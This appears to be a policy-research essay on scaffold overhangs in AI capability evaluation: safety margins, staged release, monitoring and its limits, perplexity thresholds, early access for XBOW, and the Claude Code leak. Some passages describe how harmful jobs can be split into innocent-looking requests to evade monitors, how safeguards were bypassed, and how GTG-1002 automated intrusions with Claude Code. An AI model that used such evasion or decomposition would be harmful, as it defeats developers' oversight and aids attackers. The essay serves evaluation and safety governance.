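Such conversions are rough because a scaffold's gain varies with the task. A tenfold gain in coding doesn't imply a tenfold gain in planning a biological attack. The gain also varies with the model, as the web research results for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 showed. Gains from different techniques can also overlap, and multiplying overlapping gains overstates the total.

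Some gains, such as access to files the model couldn't otherwise read, have no equivalent in training compute. Even when an equivalent exists, finding it requires a series of models that differ only in training compute, and a test that none of them has nearly solved. The sixfold rate is an estimate for general progress, and dangerous abilities may improve faster or slower.

A developer can avoid the conversion by setting the margin in points on the dangerous-capability test. It would run recent models in several strong scaffolds, take the largest overhang it finds, and add an allowance for statistical error and for growth in the overhang. This requires more test runs, but it measures the dangerous capability directly. The compute-based margin is mainly useful for checking whether a proposed number of points is plausible, or when nobody has done those runs yet.

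### Re-testing, staged release and monitoring

A margin protects against scaffolds the developer has never seen, but the developer has to choose it in advance and may make it too large or too small. The other remedies rely on information gathered once people start using the model.

Scheduled re-testing suits gradual improvements but does little about a scaffold already running on release day, because users could have the extra capability for six months before the next assessment begins. The assessment itself could then take about another month, which is the ideal under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. By comparison, XBOW published its results with GPT-5 eight days after OpenAI's system card.

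Re-testing when scaffolds improve would be faster, but someone has to define what triggers a new test. For example, a developer could commit to re-testing whenever an outside team using the same model beats the developer's own score on a public benchmark related to the threshold by more than half the safety margin. This trigger would be cheap to check, but it would miss scaffolds whose owners, including criminals, keep their results private. At the prices used in the previous section, running METR's full set of tasks in one new scaffold would cost about $49,000.

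Staged release limits who can use the model while the developer learns what it can do. When OpenAI released Astra, it restricted access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that this would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities. The first users can reveal an overhang before the public has access if some of them have capable scaffolds and report what they find. If they only use the developer's own product, the overhang will stay hidden until the next stage.

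A developer can also hold a model back altogether. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei (2026) announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and argued there that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. The pause gives testers time to try more scaffolds, although scaffolds weren't the reason for it.

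A developer can monitor for attacks without predicting which scaffolds people will build. As long as the model runs on the developer's servers, every scaffold has to send its requests there, and the developer can check them for signs of an attack. If it finds that users are getting more out of the model than expected, it can act quickly. The options in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included blocking some responses, switching users to a weaker model in one subject area, and withdrawing the model.

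Good monitoring takes a lot of computation, however. OpenAI described a system for its own training runs and evaluations in which small detectors check every token the model produces and pass suspicious activity to more capable automated investigators, which examine the agent's whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimated that the system used about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitored. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaced a concern, which may be too late if an agent can break into a computer in less time. Customers' scaffolds are also harder to monitor than a company's own, because they can divide a harmful job into requests that look innocent separately, and the developer may not see what the scaffold does between requests.

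These remedies work best together. Testing in strong existing scaffolds, with a safety margin for those testers can't access, addresses the overhang that exists at release. Staged release and monitoring can reveal mistakes in that margin while the developer can still correct them, and re-testing accounts for later improvements in scaffolds.

### Fewer options once the weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model themselves. The developer can't monitor their requests, withdraw the model, restrict access to it or switch users to a weaker one. Re-testing might still warn governments and potential victims, or affect the decision to release the next model, but it can't restore safeguards to copies that people already have.

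Safeguards inside a model offer weaker protection when its weights are public, because users can remove them by fine-tuning. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic warned that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with public weights to pass the company's tests of resistance to misuse. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing weights can require a new assessment, and testers should adapt their elicitation to the release, for example by fine-tuning the model. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to accept weaker protection of a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

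The margin is then the main remedy left, and it has to last as long as people use the model. Suppose the best scaffold on release day gives a tenfold gain, and this gain doubles every year as scaffolds improve. A developer that hosts the model and re-tests it every six months needs a margin of about 14 times, or 18 months of progress at the sixfold rate. If the weights are public and the model stays in use for three years, the margin has to be 80 times, or 29 months of progress.

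The doubling is an assumption, and it may be too pessimistic for coding. Claude Opus 5 did about as well in a year-old version of Claude Code as in the current one. If scaffolds stopped improving, the tenfold margin would be enough for both kinds of release, though public weights would still need an extra allowance for fine-tuning.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

In late November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

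Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a passage of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one eighth, its perplexity is 8. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. Evaluators can calculate perplexity without building an agent or eliciting the agent's best work, so a weak evaluation scaffold can't make the model look less capable than it is.

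For the same reason, perplexity doesn't measure what a scaffold adds. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 in the provider adapter than in the standard scaffold, but its weights were the same in both, so its perplexity on any given passage would also be the same. A limit on perplexity therefore couldn't distinguish between the two agents' capabilities.

Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A perplexity limit would similarly encourage companies to invest in scaffolds,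 which would make deployed agents more capable without changing the model's perplexity.

Companies could set a stricter perplexity limit to allow for the capability that scaffolds add, as they could with any other threshold. To decide how much stricter, they would still have to measure that gain by running models in the best scaffolds available.

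## Whether to build, publish or share scaffolds before a release

Testers can run a new model in a better scaffold only if someone has already built one and lets them use it. Since at least 2023, AI safety researchers have disagreed about whether to build and publish such scaffolds, because a better scaffold reveals what a model can do and also makes it more capable.

### Christiano's argument for early work

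Paul Christiano, who had helped set up the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR), argued in detail for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He mainly defends publishing what AI agents can and can't do, along with any design details that are hard to separate from the results. But he also argues that better scaffolds may themselves be good for safety.

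The argument starts from underinvestment in agents. In 2023, companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they were investing only millions in agents, and agent design mattered a lot, a little more money could suddenly make AI much more capable, a situation Christiano called "dry tinder".

Christiano expected investment to rise as agents became more valuable, and he expected companies to find the easy improvements quickly. Any improvement found early would no longer be available to speed up progress later. He guessed that accelerating AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days was reasonable.

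This trade can be worthwhile because Christiano valued later time more highly. Once AI systems are powerful, safety researchers can study failures in systems close to the ones they worry about, and governments pay more attention. If each day lost now gives back r days later, and a later day is worth v times as much as a day now, the trade pays off when:

r × v > 1

If r is 0.5, a later day has to be worth more than two days now, and if r is 0.25, it has to be worth more than four. Christiano's estimate for technical research was about two, which is roughly the break-even point when r is 0.5, but he thought the value of time for policy work was rising faster.

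Christiano also thought agents were a comparatively safe way to make AI more capable. People can read the steps an agent takes, and a good scaffold lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability. He considered weaker models less likely to deceive their developers.

The last part of the argument applies even if scaffolds have no safety advantage. Developers who underestimate a model may take too few precautions, for instance because they wrongly assume it can't tell a test from real use. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the good done by sharing information about capabilities is 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up progress.

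He was much less confident about improving the agents themselves. He tentatively thought the net effect was positive, but would hesitate to accelerate their development deliberately. He also saw little point in safety researchers doing work that companies would do anyway.

Some of these premises are weaker now. Christiano expected early work to give back the most time in neglected areas, and possibly less than nothing in heavily funded ones. Coding scaffolds are no longer neglected, so r has probably fallen for them, although it may still be high for scaffolds that few people work on. An agent's steps also reveal less when developers train models inside native scaffolds, because the models learn to do more of the planning themselves. Neither change weakens the case for finding out what models can do.

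### Faster progress, stronger successors and misuse

Critics worry that publishing work on agents attracts investment and gives other developers ideas. According to ARC Evals, for example, a description of its tests in GPT-4's system card inspired the creator of Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent. ARC Evals thought a similar project would soon have appeared anyway, since the developers of LangChain, an agent toolkit, had started independently.

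ARC Evals left full transcripts and detailed accounts of its agents' strengths and weaknesses out of its own 2023 report on agents. It leaned towards Christiano's view that fuller publication would reduce risk, but chose caution because some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns. It offered to consider other safety evaluators' requests for the unpublished material, and planned to share some of it with AI companies and policymakers.

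A scaffold also keeps working after the model it was built for becomes obsolete. Christiano's argument treats an improvement as something that can speed up progress only once, but a general scaffold can add to the abilities of each new model. Suppose a new model scores 50% on a dangerous task in the testers' scaffold, and another scaffold, P, would raise that to 70%. The timing of P and the testers' choice of scaffold then determine who learns about the extra 20 points, and when:

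| Situation | Testers' result | Best users on release day | Best users six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds P six months after release | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| P exists at release, but testers don't use it | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| P exists at release, and testers use it | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Building P early reduces surprise about what the old model can do, but it also gives the new model 20 more points on its first day. If testers don't use P, building it early creates a scaffold overhang at release that would not otherwise have existed. If they do, the developer learns about the higher score while it can still strengthen safeguards or delay the release. That is especially valuable for a model with public weights, which the developer can't withdraw if someone builds P six months later.

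Christiano's post focused on the risk of AI takeover, so his estimate of benefits and drawbacks is little help in judging the risk of people misusing AI. A letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) describes how a hacking group, GTG-1002, built an automated attack system around Claude Code. The group connected it to common security tools and had Claude break an intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning systems and collecting passwords.

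This partly supports the misuse objection, because a capable scaffold saved the attackers work. But the scaffold was Claude Code, a commercial product, so withholding research scaffolds would not have stopped them. Publishing a scaffold built for attacks would probably add more risk than publishing another general coding agent. Publishing test results without the scaffold's code helps attackers less and still gives the public a rough idea of what a model can do.

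### XBOW's early access to GPT-5.5

Developers can get some of the benefits of a strong scaffold without making the scaffold public by giving its builders access to a model before release. The penetration-testing company XBOW's results with GPT-5 came out a week after that model's release. For GPT-5.5, released on April 23, 2026, XBOW was in a "select group" that had the model a couple of weeks early, according to Ziegler (2026) in *GPT-5.5*.

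XBOW ran GPT-5.5 in its own agents on open-source applications, each frozen at a version with a known vulnerability. GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 40% for GPT-5. GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. It logged in to target systems in about half as many steps as the next best model.

These results compare models within XBOW's scaffold. They don't show how much XBOW's software added, because Ziegler gives no score for GPT-5.5 in a plain scaffold. They also can't be combined with XBOW's 2025 results. GPT-5 had a 79% pass rate in 2025, but its 40% miss rate here means a 60% pass rate, so the benchmark or the way XBOW ran it must have changed.

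OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners. It names the security company Irregular and the American and British governments' AI testing institutes as outside testers of hacking ability, but not XBOW. The card therefore doesn't show whether XBOW's results reached the people who decided on the release.

XBOW's benchmark results probably would not have changed GPT-5.5's risk level. OpenAI had already rated the model High for cybersecurity, and finding known flaws in web applications is consistent with that rating. The next level, Critical, concerns previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, which XBOW's benchmark doesn't test. OpenAI had also run the model in a more demanding research scaffold that pursued many lines of investigation for days. GPT-5.5 found credible weaknesses in well-defended software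 but never produced a complete working attack.

XBOW's findings could have had more influence on safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a method that bypassed GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. XBOW's evidence that an existing product could find 90% of a set of real vulnerabilities would have been a reason to finish that check before release.

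The same access might have mattered more for GPT-5, which OpenAI had rated below High, because a strong result from XBOW before release would have been evidence that the rating was too low.

Early access also gives some scaffold builders a head start. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 first in ChatGPT and Codex, with access for other software to follow, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026). XBOW's customers waited longer than ChatGPT and Codex users. Ford (2026) announced in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* on June 3, 41 days after the release, that the model was part of XBOW's product.

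Anthropic had asked XBOW for a more explicit capability assessment earlier that year. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that XBOW had a team of ten experts test Claude Mythos Preview, both in Claude Code and in XBOW's agents. On XBOW's web benchmark, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. It did worse without access to the live website than without the source code, even though every flaw was visible in the code. Testers who only give a model code to read could therefore substantially underestimate what it can do in a scaffold that lets it interact with its target.

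Scaffold builders also need a version of the model that will attempt the work. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the default GPT-5.5 refuses to write an attack on a published vulnerability, while the version for vetted defenders writes one. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to refuse less, will use it on a live target. A security scaffold running the default version might appear weak only because the model refused.

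### Conflicts of interest and leaks

XBOW benefits if customers believe that new models are powerful and that getting the most from them requires XBOW's software. It makes both claims in its reports, and ends the one on Mythos Preview by inviting readers to request a demonstration. Anthropic then quoted XBOW's praise in an update on its own work with the model. A company that depends on early access also has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

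XBOW did publish some unfavourable findings, reporting that Mythos Preview's judgement was mixed and that running a cheaper model for longer often gave better value. An incentive to exaggerate a model's power is also less dangerous in a safety test than an incentive to understate it. But XBOW might be reluctant to recommend restrictions that would keep a model out of its own product. Developers could reduce these conflicts of interest by paying for the test whatever its result and having someone independent choose the tasks.

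Confidentiality terms can also delay or block the sharing of useful findings. XBOW could not publish its Mythos results until about two months after Anthropic's invitation. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer (2026) said that non-disclosure agreements had prevented organisations with access to Mythos from sharing critical vulnerabilities they found, until Anthropic loosened the terms in May.

Every additional partner is also another route for a leak. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group guessed the model's location partly from information hackers had taken from another company. The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks.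 A letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta notes that nobody stole the model's weights, but warns that restricted models become targets soon after their capabilities are known.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of partners, even if each one is careful. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 10 partners and 63% with 200. A developer that wants to measure the scaffold overhang may need only a few of the best scaffold builders, so it can use a much smaller group than it would need for general feedback.

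### The Claude Code leak and the theft of scaffolds

Scaffolds can leak too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that on March 31, 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the full source code of Claude Code in a public software registry. Anthropic had accidentally included a source map, a file that links a finished program to its original code. Within hours, people had copied the code to several public repositories.

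Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the leak contained about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files, but no model weights. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025. Nolan writes that competitors could use the code to improve their own products, and quotes a security researcher's concern that it might help sophisticated attackers get around Anthropic's safeguards.

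Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) describes a letter in which Gottheimer warned that the United States would lose a competitive edge if someone replicated Claude. The leak didn't make that possible, because nobody can reconstruct a model from its scaffold. Someone with the leaked scaffold could, however, use it to make other models more useful.

How useful a stolen scaffold is depends on how closely it is tied to one model. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if a scaffold works well only with a particular model, a thief needs both the scaffold and the model to get the full benefit. A general scaffold is worth more because it can improve many models with little adaptation. They suggest that companies could make a stolen scaffold less useful by having it rely on tools that only AI companies or other legitimate organisations can access.

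A stolen scaffold also helps a thief only to the extent that it is better than those already available. Claude Code is fairly general, since Liu and Han ran several other developers' models in it. But they found it about as accurate as mini-SWE-agent, which is free and much simpler. The leak therefore probably added little to what attackers could do with coding agents, although it may have saved competitors some engineering work.

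A specialised attack scaffold could be more dangerous to lose. XBOW's system, for example, works with many models. A thief could run such a scaffold with an open-weight model, where no developer could monitor the requests, and switch to a stronger model as soon as one came out. Nobody has published a comparison of XBOW's system with the best free alternatives, so how much a thief would gain is unknown. If a scaffold like this leaked, developers would have to assume that attackers had it when they tested their next model.
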